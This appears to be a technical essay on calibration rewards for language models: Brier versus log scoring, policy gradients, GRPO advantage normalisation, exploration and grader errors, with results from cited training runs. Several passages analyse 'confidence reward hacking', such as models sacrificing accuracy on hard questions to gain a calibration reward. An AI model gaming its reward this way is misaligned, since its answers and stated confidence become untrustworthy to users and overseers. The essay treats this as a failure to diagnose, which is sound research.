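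*The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the fading Brier signal as an implicit regularisation towards calibrated mid-range probabilities. This is reasonable for a model that starts with mid-range confidence, because its confidence changes more slowly as it approaches zero or one. But the weak signal also keeps a model that starts at 0.999 near 0.999.

Adding the two scores avoids the problem. For a yes-no question, the combined signal is (p − q)(1 + 2q(1 − q)), which is between 1 and 1.5 times the log signal. *Narrow Decision Models* recommends such a sum, partly on the grounds that the bounded quadratic term keeps a few mislabelled examples from dominating. But adding a bounded term doesn't limit the log term, whose signal is already capped at 1 per example by the sigmoid.

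### The policy gradient for a written number

A model that writes its confidence chooses among levels c₁, …, c_K, such as 0.9 and 0.99. Let πᵢ be the probability that it writes level cᵢ after a given answer, computed by a softmax from scores ηᵢ (the logits):

$$\pi_i = \frac{e^{\eta_i}}{\sum_j e^{\eta_j}}.$$

If the answer has success probability p, writing cᵢ earns an expected reward of

$$u_i = p\,R(c_i,1) + (1-p)\,R(c_i,0),$$

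and the model averages J = Σ πⱼuⱼ. Raising one logit raises that level's probability and lowers the others in proportion: the derivative of πⱼ with respect to ηᵢ is πᵢ(1 − πᵢ) when j = i, and −πᵢπⱼ otherwise. Therefore

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \eta_i} = \pi_i u_i - \pi_i\sum_j \pi_j u_j = \pi_i\,(u_i - J).$$

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) derives this for the Brier reward, and the same steps work for any reward. A confidence level becomes more likely if its reward is above the model's current average, and the update is proportional to how often the model already writes that level. The slope of the reward in q does not appear in the update. A correctness reward adds the same amount to every uᵢ, so it cancels out.

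Treating each confidence level as a single choice is a simplification, because a number such as 0.99 usually spans several tokens. The same formula still applies at each token, where uᵢ is the average reward over all the numbers the model might go on to complete from there.

The optimiser doesn't know uᵢ. It estimates the gradient from sampled rollouts, with noise that the next section covers.

Now suppose p is 0.9 and the model writes 0.9 half the time and 0.99 half the time. Writing 0.99 loses 0.0081 of expected reward under the Brier rule and 0.144 under the log rule. With two levels, the push towards the better one is the product of their probabilities and this gap:

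$$0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.0081 \approx 0.002, \qquad 0.5 \times 0.5 \times 0.144 \approx 0.036.$$

The log push is about 18 times larger. The ratio is smaller than 50 because the gap depends on the curvature over the whole distance between the two levels, not just its extreme value at 0.99.

Much of the log reward's advantage depends on the calibration weight. If the reward also trains the answer and the script clips confidence at 0.01, the largest safe weight for the log reward is 0.22. At that weight, the log push falls to 0.008, about four times the Brier push at weight 1. The advantage shrinks further when overconfidence is severe. If p is 0.5 and the model splits its reports evenly between 0.5 and 0.99, the push towards 0.5 is 0.060 under Brier at weight 1 and 0.088 under log at weight 0.22.

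Both rules behave the same way near zero as near one. With p = 0.1 and an even split between reporting 0.1 and 0.01, the push is again 0.002 for the Brier score and 0.036 for the logarithmic score. The hybrid's push is only 0.001, so it is slower than either rule to raise a confidence that is too close to zero.

### A model that always writes 0.99

If a model always writes 0.99, that level's expected reward equals the average J, and every other level has probability 0. Every term πᵢ(uᵢ − J) is therefore zero under both rules, no matter how wrong 0.99 is.

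If a policy always states a confidence of 0.99, the log reward does not change that confidence, even though a wrong answer gets −4.61. The reward acts on the confidence through the derivative of ln πᵢ with respect to ηᵢ, which is 1 − πᵢ, and this is zero when πᵢ = 1. The penalty still affects the reasoning and answer tokens if the reward trains them. With q fixed at 0.99, RLCR gives about 1 for a right answer and −0.98 for a wrong one, so it becomes an ordinary correctness reward at about twice the usual scale.

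A softmax never reaches exactly zero, so in practice a small push remains. The next table compares the signals for p = 0.9.

| Situation | Brier | Log |
|---|---|---|
| Slope in q, at q = 0.99 | −0.18 | −9.09 |
| Slope in the sigmoid's input, at q = 0.99 | −0.0018 | −0.09 |
| Written number, 0.9 in 50% of samples: push towards 0.9 | 0.0020 | 0.036 |
| Written number, 0.9 in 1% of samples: push towards 0.9 | 0.00008 | 0.0014 |
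| Written number, always 0.99 | 0 | 0 |

A model that writes 0.9 only 1% of the time gets a weaker learning signal from the log reward than an evenly split model gets from the Brier reward. A developer could match the log reward's advantage without changing the rule by raising the share of 0.9 from 1% to about 23%. Exploration, meaning how often the model tries other confidence levels, can therefore matter more than the choice of rule.

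Sampling makes this worse. If the model states a confidence of 0.9 in one of every hundred responses on average, a group of 32 rollouts contains no 0.9 about 72% of the time. When every rollout in a group states the same confidence, the group provides no information about whether a different confidence would have earned more reward.

A larger learning signal does not guarantee faster training. *Blockwise Advantage Estimation for Multi-Objective RL with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) trains the confidence part of each response with its own reward, using either the Brier score or a clipped log score. Accuracy rose more slowly with the log score, although the final results were strong.

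### How little the written numbers vary

Wang's team used three released models, Qwen3-8B, Gemma4-E2B and OLMo3-7B, to sample ten responses to each question in a mathematics training set. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 0.5. The models stated the same few high confidence values for wrong answers as for right ones.

The team then trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR. The number of distinct confidence values per question stayed low throughout, and ECE fell while AUROC on the training data did not improve. Wang and colleagues interpret this as the model moving probability among a few dominant values until its average confidence was about right, without learning to separate right answers from wrong ones. The trained model answered 39.1% fewer questions correctly on the hard MinervaMath problems than on the easier Math500, but its mean confidence was only 9.7% lower.

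Averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks in the same paper, RLCR raised AUROC from 0.72 to 0.82, so that interpretation is too strong for RLCR in general. Training with concentrated confidence evidently still teaches the model something about which answers are right, even if it leaves much of the confidence scale unused.

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports similar concentration in mathematics and programming. It measures this in "effective levels", the number of equally common confidence values that would give the same concentration. There were fewer than ten effective levels whether the model was trained with a correctness reward, RLCR or DCPO. Many answers then share exactly the same confidence. On the mathematics benchmarks, a user of the RLCR model had only 15 distinct thresholds for accepting or rejecting answers, compared with 34 for the model before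 training.

Both rules penalise random variation in the report, so training reduces it. If a model's reports after a given answer have mean m and variance v, their average squared error is the squared error of m plus v. The model can reduce v to zero by always reporting the same number after that answer. This does no harm if the number is right and different answers get different numbers. Damani and colleagues found that RLCR's reports for a fixed answer varied little when they resampled the uncertainty analysis, and they count this as a strength. But if the reports are consistently wrong, training removes variation that it would need to correct them.

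### Restoring exploration

Raising the sampling temperature is the simplest remedy. Temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1, so values above 1 flatten the distribution. If a model chooses between two confidence levels and gives the rarer one a probability of 1% at temperature 1, raising the temperature to 2 increases that probability to about 9%.

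| Temperature | Share of the rarer level | Chance that 32 rollouts include it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.14% | 4% |
| 1.0 | 1.0% | 28% |
| 1.5 | 4.5% | 77% |

Damani and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which makes rare confidence levels even rarer, and Fan's team sampled at 1.0. These calculations support a higher temperature, but neither team's main results isolate its effect on confidence. A high temperature also makes the reasoning more random, so a developer may want to apply it only to the confidence tokens. The trainer must then compute those tokens' probabilities at the same temperature, or the update will not match the distribution that produced the samples.

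Another option is to start reinforcement learning from a pretrained base model, before post-training has narrowed its outputs, as Damani and colleagues did for RLCR. Their masked run started from a correctness-trained model instead and had a poor AUROC. This supports starting from a base model, but the masked run also trained fewer of the tokens, which could also explain the result. A base model isn't necessarily well calibrated, though. Theirs had an AUROC of 0.54 before training, so starting there may preserve variety without supplying useful confidence values.

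The best evidence is for supervised warm-up, which trains the model on example confidences before reinforcement learning begins. In Wang and colleagues' method, CalibSFT, the model answers each question 50 times. Each response gets a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and its own outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 40% of the responses are right, right answers get a target of 0.7 and wrong ones 0.2. The targets differ, but their average is still 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.4, so the best single confidence for the question is unchanged.

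Of these raw targets, 61% were exactly 0 or 1, because the model solved many of the questions either every time or never. CalibSFT therefore draws equal numbers of examples for each target value. It trains the confidence on all of these examples, but the reasoning and answer only on correct responses, so that the model doesn't learn to imitate bad solutions.

Wang and colleagues tested the warm-up on Qwen3-8B with five reinforcement-learning methods, including RLCR, which uses the Brier score, and Rewarding Doubt, which uses a logarithmic reward. Each entry in the table is an average over eight benchmarks.

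| Training | AUROC, mathematics | ECE, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.72 | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Warm-up only | 0.80 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 0.82 | 0.14 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| Warm-up, then RLCR | 0.86 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.18 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.81 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Warm-up, then Rewarding Doubt | 0.87 | 0.14 | 0.74 | 0.19 |

The warm-up raised AUROC by two to six points. Without it, RLCR and Rewarding Doubt differed by about one point in either direction. This fits the calculation that exploration matters more than the scoring rule, but the methods also differ in other ways, since Rewarding Doubt trained only the confidence, starting from a model already trained for correctness. The warm-up also teaches calibration directly, as well as widening the range of confidence values the model gives, so the gain does not come from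 exploration alone.

A warm-up can also reduce accuracy. For mathematics, Damani and colleagues first trained their model on 500 of its own solutions, with uncertainty analyses written by DeepSeek-R1. After RLCR, AUROC was 0.78 with the warm-up and 0.67 without it, but accuracy on other kinds of question was 43.8% instead of 50.9%. They suspect that the warm-up made the model forget some of what it knew. Better analyses are a more likely cause of the AUROC gain than a wider range of confidence scores, because the researchers did not ask DeepSeek-R1 for scores. With CalibSFT, by contrast, average accuracy across the five methods rose by 1.2 points on mathematics and 1.5 on other tasks.

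A reward can also encourage varied confidence values directly. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds uniqueness and entropy terms to a reward that includes the Brier score. If the bonus for variety is large enough, however, a model could increase its reward by varying its confidence at random.

### When the probability of an option is the confidence

Some models choose from a fixed list of options instead of writing a confidence number, and the probability of the chosen option serves as the confidence. For these models, a reward that looks similar to those for written confidence works quite differently.

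Let πⱼ be the probability of option j, and let yⱼ be 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. The model samples an option and receives yⱼ − πⱼ, its correctness minus its probability, which the optimiser treats as a fixed number. Since πⱼ times the gradient of ln πⱼ is the gradient of πⱼ, the expected update is

$$\sum_j \pi_j\,(y_j-\pi_j)\,\nabla\ln\pi_j \;=\; \sum_j (y_j-\pi_j)\,\nabla\pi_j \;=\; -\tfrac12\,\nabla\sum_j(\pi_j-y_j)^2.$$

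The update follows half the gradient of the Brier score summed over the options. With two options, half that sum is the Brier score of a single probability, so the signal is 2(p − q)q(1 − q), the same as for the sigmoid. It also fades near 0 and 1, even though the model was trained by sampling.

*Narrow Decision Models* credits this identity to the creator of an open-source decision model and concludes from it that sampling is useful when a developer sees only the outcome of the chosen option. For example, an office may learn only whether it sent a document to the right unit. If the correct option is known, differentiating the score gives the same average update without the sampling noise.

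The probability of an option is both the model's confidence in that option and how often the model tries it. These are separate for a written confidence, since a model can write "0.6" with probability 0.999. If the formula were applied to written numbers, the reward a − q would have the expected value p − q, which is highest at q = 0, so the model would learn to write 0 after every answer.

The opposite mistake is to use the Brier score itself as the reward for a sampled option. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) reports one run with this reward, in which accuracy on SST-5, a sentiment dataset with five classes, fell from 0.636 to 0.111. Random guessing would give about 0.2. If the reward scored only the sampled option, confidence reward hacking would explain the drop. A correct option with probability 0.6 gets a reward of −0.16, while a wrong one with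 probability 0.1 gets −0.01, so training favours unlikely wrong options. Accuracy was 0.624 when the reward was correctness minus probability.

A developer can also let the model write out its reasoning but compute the confidence from token probabilities instead of sampling it. Fan and colleagues' method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and uses their relative probability at the end of the response as the confidence. This confidence is a sigmoid of the difference between the two logits, so the optimiser can differentiate a squared-error loss directly. The signal again contains the factor q(1 − q), but the model has no established tendency to express high confidence through the reserved tokens, so the confidence probably starts far enough from 1 for the fading signal to do little harm.

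On mathematics, CREDO gave users 372 distinct thresholds and RLCR gave them 15. When models trained on programming answered mathematics questions, ECE was 0.117 for CREDO and 0.170 for RLCR. These gains don't come from the readout alone, because CREDO also changes how strongly each rollout trains the answer. In a more limited test, Fan and colleagues left the RLCR model unchanged and replaced its sampled number with the average over its digit probabilities. AUROC on mathematics rose from 0.831 to 0.852, while ECE stayed almost the same (0.159 and 0.163). This suggests that sampling a single number discards some of what the model has learned about its answers.

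## Reward variance and how advantages are computed

An optimiser works from the rewards of sampled answers, not from their expected value. Those rewards vary even when the stated confidence q stays the same, because some answers turn out right and others wrong. If the true success probability is p, the reward is R(q,1) with probability p and R(q,0) otherwise, so its variance is

$$\mathrm{Var} = p(1-p)\,\big[R(q,1)-R(q,0)\big]^2.$$

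The gap in the bracket is 2q − 1 for the Brier reward and ln(q/(1 − q)) for the log reward. Both gaps are zero at q = 0.5.

| True p | Stated q | Brier variance | Log variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.058 | 0.43 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.0095 | 0.21 |
| 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.0010 | 0.048 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.16 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.24 | 5.3 |
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.25 | 11.9 |

For an honest model, the reward variance is bounded under both rules. It peaks at 0.0625 for the Brier reward, when p is about 0.85 or 0.15, and at 0.44 for the log reward, when p is about 0.92 or 0.08. As p gets closer to 0 or 1, the log variance falls again because errors become rare faster than their penalties grow. The log variance grows without limit only when q approaches 0 or 1 and p does not.

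Overconfident models start training in that region. The average stated confidence of Damani and colleagues' base model on HotpotQA was probably about 0.93, judging by its accuracy and ECE.

Adding a correctness reward of 1 widens the reward gap between correct and incorrect answers at confidence q. The gap becomes 2q for RLCR and 1 + k ln(q/(1 − q)) for the log reward with weight k. If the script clips confidence at 0.01 and the log reward has its largest safe weight, 0.22, the gap at q = 0.99 is 2.00, compared with 1.98 for RLCR. The log reward therefore produces extreme variance only when used alone or at a high weight. At a safe weight, its worst case is about the same as the Brier reward's.

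### Signal compared with noise

The noise in a reward matters only relative to the size of the differences the model learns from, so a large variance does not by itself make a reward worse. Multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the variance by a hundred, but the differences also grow tenfold. Optimisers such as Adam largely cancel such a change because they divide each parameter's update by the recent size of its gradients.

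Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, and the optimiser compares one rollout that states 0.9 with another that states 0.99. On average the first earns 0.0081 more under the Brier rule. The standard deviation of the difference is the square root of the two variances added together:

$$\sqrt{0.09\,(0.8^2+0.98^2)} \approx 0.38.$$

Under the Brier rule, the ratio of signal (the average difference) to noise (its standard deviation) is about 0.02. Under the log rule, the average difference is 0.144 and its standard deviation is 1.53, which gives a ratio of 0.095. The log reward is noisier here, but its signal is larger by a much bigger factor. The average difference reaches two standard errors after about 8,800 such pairs under the Brier rule and about 450 under the log rule.

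The advantage disappears in the middle of the scale. The next table gives the ratio for three comparisons, first with each rule alone and then with a correctness reward of 1 added.

| Comparison | Brier alone | Log alone | Correctness + Brier, k = 1 | Correctness + log, k = 0.22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 against 0.99, p = 0.9 | 0.021 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.042 |
| 0.5 against 0.6, p = 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.013 | 0.006 |
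| 0.5 against 0.99, p = 0.5 | 0.49 | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.31 |

The last row describes a badly overconfident model, where the log score's variance is highest. The signal is also strongest there, so a few dozen pairs are enough to detect it under either rule. High variance at the start of training can destabilise individual updates, but the direction in which confidence should move is still clear.

The correctness reward lowers every ratio because it adds a difference between right and wrong answers that is unrelated to the stated confidence. Near 0.5, this noise is much larger than the effect of small confidence errors on the reward. RLCR's ratio is about twice the log reward's near 0.5 and about a quarter of it near 0.99, in line with the curvatures at these weights.

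### One extreme reward in a group

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each rollout's reward, so one extreme reward changes the advantage of every other rollout. The table applies each scoring rule alone to a group of eight answers, of which five are right with a stated confidence of 0.9, two are wrong at 0.6, and one is wrong at 0.99.

| Rollouts | Brier reward | Minus the mean | Then divided by the standard deviation | Log reward | Minus the mean | Then divided by the standard deviation |
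|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five right, q = 0.9 | −0.01 | +0.21 | +0.65 | −0.11 | +0.77 | +0.53 |
| Two wrong, q = 0.6 | −0.36 | −0.14 | −0.44 | −0.92 | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| One wrong, q = 0.99 | −0.98 | −0.76 | −2.35 | −4.61 | −3.73 | −2.57 |

The error at 0.99 lowers the mean log reward to −0.87, close to the −0.92 that an error at 0.6 earns, so the two errors at 0.6 have almost no effect on the update. If the eighth rollout had been another error at 0.6, each of those two errors would have had an advantage of −0.51 instead of −0.05. Under the Brier rule, the same replacement would change each advantage only from −0.14 to −0.22.

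This adds noise but not bias. *AlphaBet* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that subtracting the group mean keeps the direction of the expected update and only multiplies its size by 1 − 1/G, where G is the group size. For eight rollouts the factor is 7/8, which acts like a slightly lower learning rate. One extreme rollout does not make a learned baseline such as PPO's jump, although that rollout still has a large advantage.

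Adding a correctness reward makes the problem milder. The errors at 0.6 then have advantages of −0.77 under RLCR and −0.63 under the log reward at weight 0.22, before any division. The shifting baseline matters most when a developer trains only the confidence tokens with the log reward alone.

### What the division removes

Standard GRPO then divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This keeps updates similar in size across questions even though the log reward's variance is uneven, but it also discards some information about the relative sizes of the rewards, which a scoring rule depends on.

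The loss is complete when a group contains only two different rewards. If a share x of the rollouts earns the higher one, the advantages after division are

$$+\sqrt{\frac{1-x}{x}} \quad\text{and}\quad -\sqrt{\frac{x}{1-x}},$$

whatever the two rewards were. A model that states 0.99 after every answer produces exactly this kind of group. With five right answers out of eight, the advantages are +0.77 and −1.29 under RLCR, under correctness plus log at any weight, and under the correctness reward alone. For the most uniformly overconfident models, where the rules differ most in what they charge, standard GRPO makes no distinction between them.

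*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) analyses the same weighting for rewards of 0 and 1. When a model usually succeeds on a question, the division penalises its wrong answers more than it reinforces its right ones. This may not harm accuracy and may even improve it. The effect on confidence depends on whether the rollouts in a group have the same outcome.

### Forecasts that share one outcome

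In forecasting, the model states the probability of an event, and every rollout on a question meets the same outcome. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, show that the division then distorts the probability the reward favours. When the event happens, the optimiser divides by σ₁, the spread of the rewards R(q,1) across the group. When it doesn't happen, the divisor is σ₀, the spread of R(q,0). For large groups, the reward for stating q therefore behaves like

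$$\frac{p}{\sigma_1}\,R(q,1)+\frac{1-p}{\sigma_0}\,R(q,0),$$

where p is now the probability of the event. If the forecasts lie mostly above 0.5, σ₀ is larger than σ₁, so the division weakens the penalty for overconfidence.

The formulas for proper rules show how far this goes. A small change in q changes R(q,1) by (1 − q)C(q) and R(q,0) by −qC(q), where C(q) is the rule's curvature. If the forecasts cluster closely around a value q, then σ₀/σ₁ is about q/(1 − q). The curvature cancels, and the forecast that the divided reward favours, written p*, satisfies

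$$\frac{p^*}{1-p^*} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{q}{1-q}.$$

Suppose the event has probability p = 0.7 and the model correctly forecasts 0.7. The favoured forecast is then 0.84. Once the model moves to 0.84, the favoured forecast becomes 0.93, and then 0.97. The forecasts approach 1 whenever p is above 0.5 and approach 0 whenever it is below. This is the same for Brier and log because C(q) has dropped out.

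Bereket and Leskovec observed that outcome in a small synthetic experiment. They gave each of 20 question categories its own random success rate and used the log reward to train a minimal model to pick a probability between 0.01 and 0.99 for each category. Standard GRPO drove the forecasts to 0.01 or 0.99, with an ECE of 0.239. If success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a model that always gives the extreme forecast on the correct side has an ECE of 0.24, so the collapse was nearly total. Without the division, the ECE was 0.002.

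They then trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether suppressing a gene would strongly affect a cell, using results from a real laboratory screen. The ECE was 0.292 with the division and 0.036 without it. PPO reached 0.038, and RLOO, which compares each rollout with the mean of the others and does not divide, reached 0.040. Accuracy was 67% or 68% in every case, so a developer tracking only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the synthetic task, they also tried very tight limits on how far each update could move the token probabilities. Calibration barely changed, so the division is the cause of the miscalibration, rather than PPO-style clipping.

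For the Brier reward, Bereket and Leskovec calculated the bias but did not train a model. Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) did train one, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They used the Brier reward to train a 14-billion-parameter model on 10,000 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with four rollouts per question. After standard GRPO, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were in the lowest or highest tenth of the scale, many at exactly 0 or 1. After an otherwise identical run without the division, the share was 7.9%.

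Some events really are nearly certain, so making fewer extreme forecasts doesn't necessarily make the forecasts better. But a later run without the division, on a larger training set, had an ECE of 0.054, compared with 0.089 for the untrained model. That run also penalized gibberish and missing explanations, because the team's first model without the division sometimes switched languages or wrote broken sentences. Turtel and colleagues warn that omitting the division makes training more sensitive to outliers, and note that the Brier score's bounds reduce this risk. The risk is greater with a log reward.

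Ye and colleagues trained GLM-4.5-Air with and without the division under both rules. The model searches news articles and then gives probabilities for two or more possible outcomes of an event. With either reward, the division made both the Brier and log scores progressively worse but hardly changed how often the model's top choice was right. Most of the damage was to calibration, and the forecasts became too extreme. The log reward had a floor at ln 0.001, which makes it improper, but the floor was the same with and without the division.

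They also prove that with three or more outcomes, the distortion can sharpen the forecast, flatten it, or move probability from one outcome to another, depending on how much the rewards vary under each outcome. A developer with a multi-outcome task therefore can't assume the error will always be overconfidence.

### Answers with outcomes of their own

When a model answers a question and rates its answer, each rollout has its own outcome, so the rewards for right and wrong answers in the same group are divided by the same standard deviation. In a very large group, this division only changes how much each question counts, and the best confidence for any one question is still p, the probability that the answer is correct.

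Dividing by the standard deviation still distorts confidence across questions. Bereket and Leskovec point out that Dr GRPO, the variant Tan and colleagues used, drops this division because its designers saw it as a bias related to question difficulty. Suppose a model answers two equally common kinds of question, getting 95% of one kind and 50% of the other right, and can't tell them apart. Its best shared confidence is 0.725. The division weights each kind by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the fraction the model gets right. The weights are 4.6 for the easy questions and 2 for the hard ones, which raises the best shared confidence to 0.81.

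A stronger bias arises in small groups when every sampled answer to a question is right. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on a question and states either 0.9 or 0.95, with equal chance. If all the answers in a group are right, RLCR gives a reward of 0.9975 for stating 0.95 and 0.99 for stating 0.9. Before dividing by the standard deviation, the advantages are about +0.004 and −0.004. The standard deviation is also about 0.004, so the division turns them into +1 and −1, an increase of more than 250 times. In a group that also contains a few errors, the standard deviation is around 0.5, so the division only doubles the advantages that discourage stating 0.95.

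With 32 rollouts, the number Damani and colleagues use, every answer to this question is right in 3.4% of groups. After the division, those groups contribute an average of about 0.07 in favour of stating 0.95. All the other groups together contribute about 0.003 against it. Training would therefore move the model towards 0.95, even though 0.9 is correct and has the higher expected reward. On questions the model rarely gets right, groups in which every answer is wrong instead push confidence towards 0.

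In a group of two rollouts, unequal rewards always produce advantages of +1 and −1. Suppose one rollout states 0.9 and the other 0.99, and each has a probability p = 0.9 of being right. The rollout at 0.99 gets the higher reward, and so the +1, whenever it is right, which is 90% of the time, and it gets −1 otherwise. The result is the same under every proper rule that gives a higher reward for more confidence in a right answer and a lower reward for more confidence in a wrong one.

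These calculations are a good reason for RLCR and Tan's team to omit the division. A developer who wants to control the overall size of updates can divide all the advantages in a large batch by one number, which keeps the differences between questions. Developers also commonly limit the size of the whole gradient, as Turtel and colleagues do. But if that limit applies often, it shrinks the gradients from batches with the worst errors more than the rest, which weakens the log reward's correction of those errors.

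Some GRPO variants skip questions whose rollouts are all right or all wrong, since a correctness reward provides no signal on them. With a scoring rule, skipping these questions changes which stated confidence earns the highest expected reward. If a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.9, 43% of groups of eight rollouts are entirely right. The share of right answers in the remaining groups is 0.82, so the model learns to state 0.82 instead of 0.9. Because this filtering pulls confidence towards 0.5, a developer should turn it off when training confidence.

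### Grader errors

A grader that makes random mistakes moves the best report by the same amount under both rules, as the section on clipping showed, but a single mistake changes the reward more under the log rule. If the grader marks a right answer wrong, the reward falls by the gap in the variance formula. At q = 0.99, this gap is 0.98 for the Brier reward and 4.60 for the log reward. At q = 0.6, it is 0.20 and 0.41. A mistake on an answer stated at 0.99 therefore changes the reward about 5 times as much as one at 0.6 under the Brier rule, and about 11 times as much under the log rule.

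Suppose a model's answers are always right, but the grader reverses its verdict on 1% of them. Under both rules, stating a confidence of 0.99 then earns the highest expected reward. Stating 0.999 instead lowers the expected reward about 170 times as much under the log rule as under the Brier rule, so the log reward pushes the model much harder toward 0.99, although 0.999 is closer to the truth. The Brier reward does less damage here only because it barely trains confidences this close to 1.

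The same grader also removes much of the reason for choosing the log rule. When 99.9% of answers are right, it marks 98.9% as right, and when 99% are right, it marks 98.0% as right. A tenfold difference in the true error rate therefore becomes a less than twofold difference in the measured rate.

Clipping the confidence at the grader's error rate sacrifices nothing in this case. If the grader reverses a share e of its verdicts at random, the best report always lies between e and 1 − e, so a clipping limit of e keeps the log reward strictly proper over the whole range that honest reports can occupy. A lower limit only adds variance. To estimate e, the developer can check a few hundred verdicts by hand. A calibrated report q can then be converted to an estimate of true correctness with

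$$p=\frac{q-e}{1-2e}.$$

Real graders rarely reject right answers and accept wrong ones at the same rate. A grader that requires an exact string match mostly errs by rejecting right answers in unexpected wording. If it rejects 5% of right answers and accepts no wrong ones, the best report for an answer with probability p of being right is 0.95p. The model may also learn which kinds of wording the grader rejects and lower its confidence for those answers. Its confidence would then predict the grader's verdict better than it predicts whether the answer is right. An ECE computed with the same grader cannot detect this, so the evaluation needs a sample marked by people or a better grader.

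### Scoring every confidence on the same answer

Much of the noise in the earlier comparisons came from comparing confidences attached to different answers. If one rollout gives a confidence of 0.9 and another gives 0.99, the difference in their rewards depends mostly on which answer was right. Scoring both confidences on the same answer removes much of that noise and cancels out the correctness reward.

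When both confidence levels are scored on the same answer, the signal-to-noise ratio at p = 0.9 rises from 0.02 to 0.15 under the Brier rule and from 0.095 to 0.20 under the log rule. The optimiser then needs about 180 answers to distinguish the two levels under the Brier rule and 100 under the log rule, instead of 8,800 and 450 pairs of separate answers. Most of the log reward's statistical advantage near certainty therefore depends on comparing the levels on separate answers.

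ConfTuner, a supervised method by Li and colleagues (2025), applies this idea to every confidence level at once. Tan and colleagues describe its objective as a discretised Brier loss. After a given answer, the model assigns a probability πᵢ to each confidence token, with value cᵢ. Instead of sampling one token, the developer computes the average squared error over all of them,

$$\sum_i \pi_i\,(c_i-a)^2,$$

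and differentiates it directly. The result is the update that reinforcement learning would produce on average from infinitely many confidence samples after that answer. Even a level that sampling would usually miss enters this loss every time, weighted by its probability. The gradient for a rare level is still small, so the method removes the sampling noise without solving the exploration problem entirely. The outcome a also remains random, and the loss still needs many answers to establish whether 0.9 or 0.99 is correct.

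The same average works with a clipped log reward in place of the squared error. Computing it requires access to the model's token probabilities and is simplest when each confidence level is a single token. The average does not reinforce the sampled answer or the reasoning before the number. To train those too, a developer can use the averaged score as the reward for the preceding text. This leaves the expected reward unchanged and removes the variance from sampling the number.

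Sampling several confidences after one fixed answer has a similar effect within ordinary reinforcement learning. But if those samples form a GRPO group, they all share one outcome, as forecasts of the same event do. Dividing by the standard deviation of their rewards would then push the model's confidence towards 0 or 1, as it did in Bereket and Leskovec's experiments.

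## What training runs report, and how to compare the two rules fairly

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B twice with the same settings, adding the Brier reward to the correctness reward in one run and the log reward in the other, both at weight 1. The table also includes their correctness-only run.

| Training reward | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, six other datasets | ECE | AUROC |
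|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Correctness + Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |
| Correctness + log | 59.5% | 0.07 | 0.68 | 53.6% | 0.21 | 0.67 |

The Brier run is ahead or level everywhere, but the margins are small. The HotpotQA test set has 1,000 questions, so the difference between two accuracies near 60% has a standard error of up to about 2.2 points, and the observed gap is 2.6. On the six other datasets the standard error is below one point, so the gap there is probably more than test-set noise. It could still come from chance variation between training runs, because there is only one result for each rule. The description of the comparison also omits the clipping limit for the log reward, which affects how large the worst penalties are and the largest safe weight.

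The ECE of 0.03 is about as low as this test can measure. If a perfectly calibrated model spread 1,000 answers evenly over ten bins, chance alone would give it an average ECE of about 0.03. The log run's 0.07 is above that level, so it looks like real miscalibration.

### A possible case of selective hacking

Accuracy stayed reasonable in the log run, so Damani and colleagues saw no sign of confidence reward hacking. Reasonable accuracy rules out a total collapse like the one in their five-arm task, but not selective hacking, in which the model gives up only on questions it finds hard.

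Two thirds of their training questions lacked at least one of the two relevant paragraphs, and a model's honest confidence on many of those would fall below 0.648, the log reward's break-even point. But the HotpotQA test questions kept both paragraphs, so a model that had learned to give up when one was missing would lose little accuracy on them.

Tan and colleagues observed this pattern when they trained Qwen 3 (4B) with the same reward on a similar dataset. Accuracy on questions with both relevant paragraphs was 62.8%, compared with 66.6% under correctness-only training, a loss of 3.8 points. With one paragraph missing, it was 26.3%, compared with 43.4%. The log run by Damani and colleagues lost 3.5 points on complete questions, so it may have been hacking on the incomplete ones, and its accuracy on those would show whether it was.

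### The same two losses in a classifier

The same paper also compares the rules without reinforcement learning. Damani and colleagues trained two separate classifiers to read the correctness-trained model's solution and output a probability that it was right. One classifier minimised the log loss and the other the squared error. Both used a 7-billion-parameter model and the same answers, so accuracy could not change.

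| Training data | Tested on | ECE, log loss | ECE, squared error | AUROC, log loss | AUROC, squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | HotpotQA | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| HotpotQA | Six other datasets | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Mathematics | Mathematics | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Mathematics | Five other datasets | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

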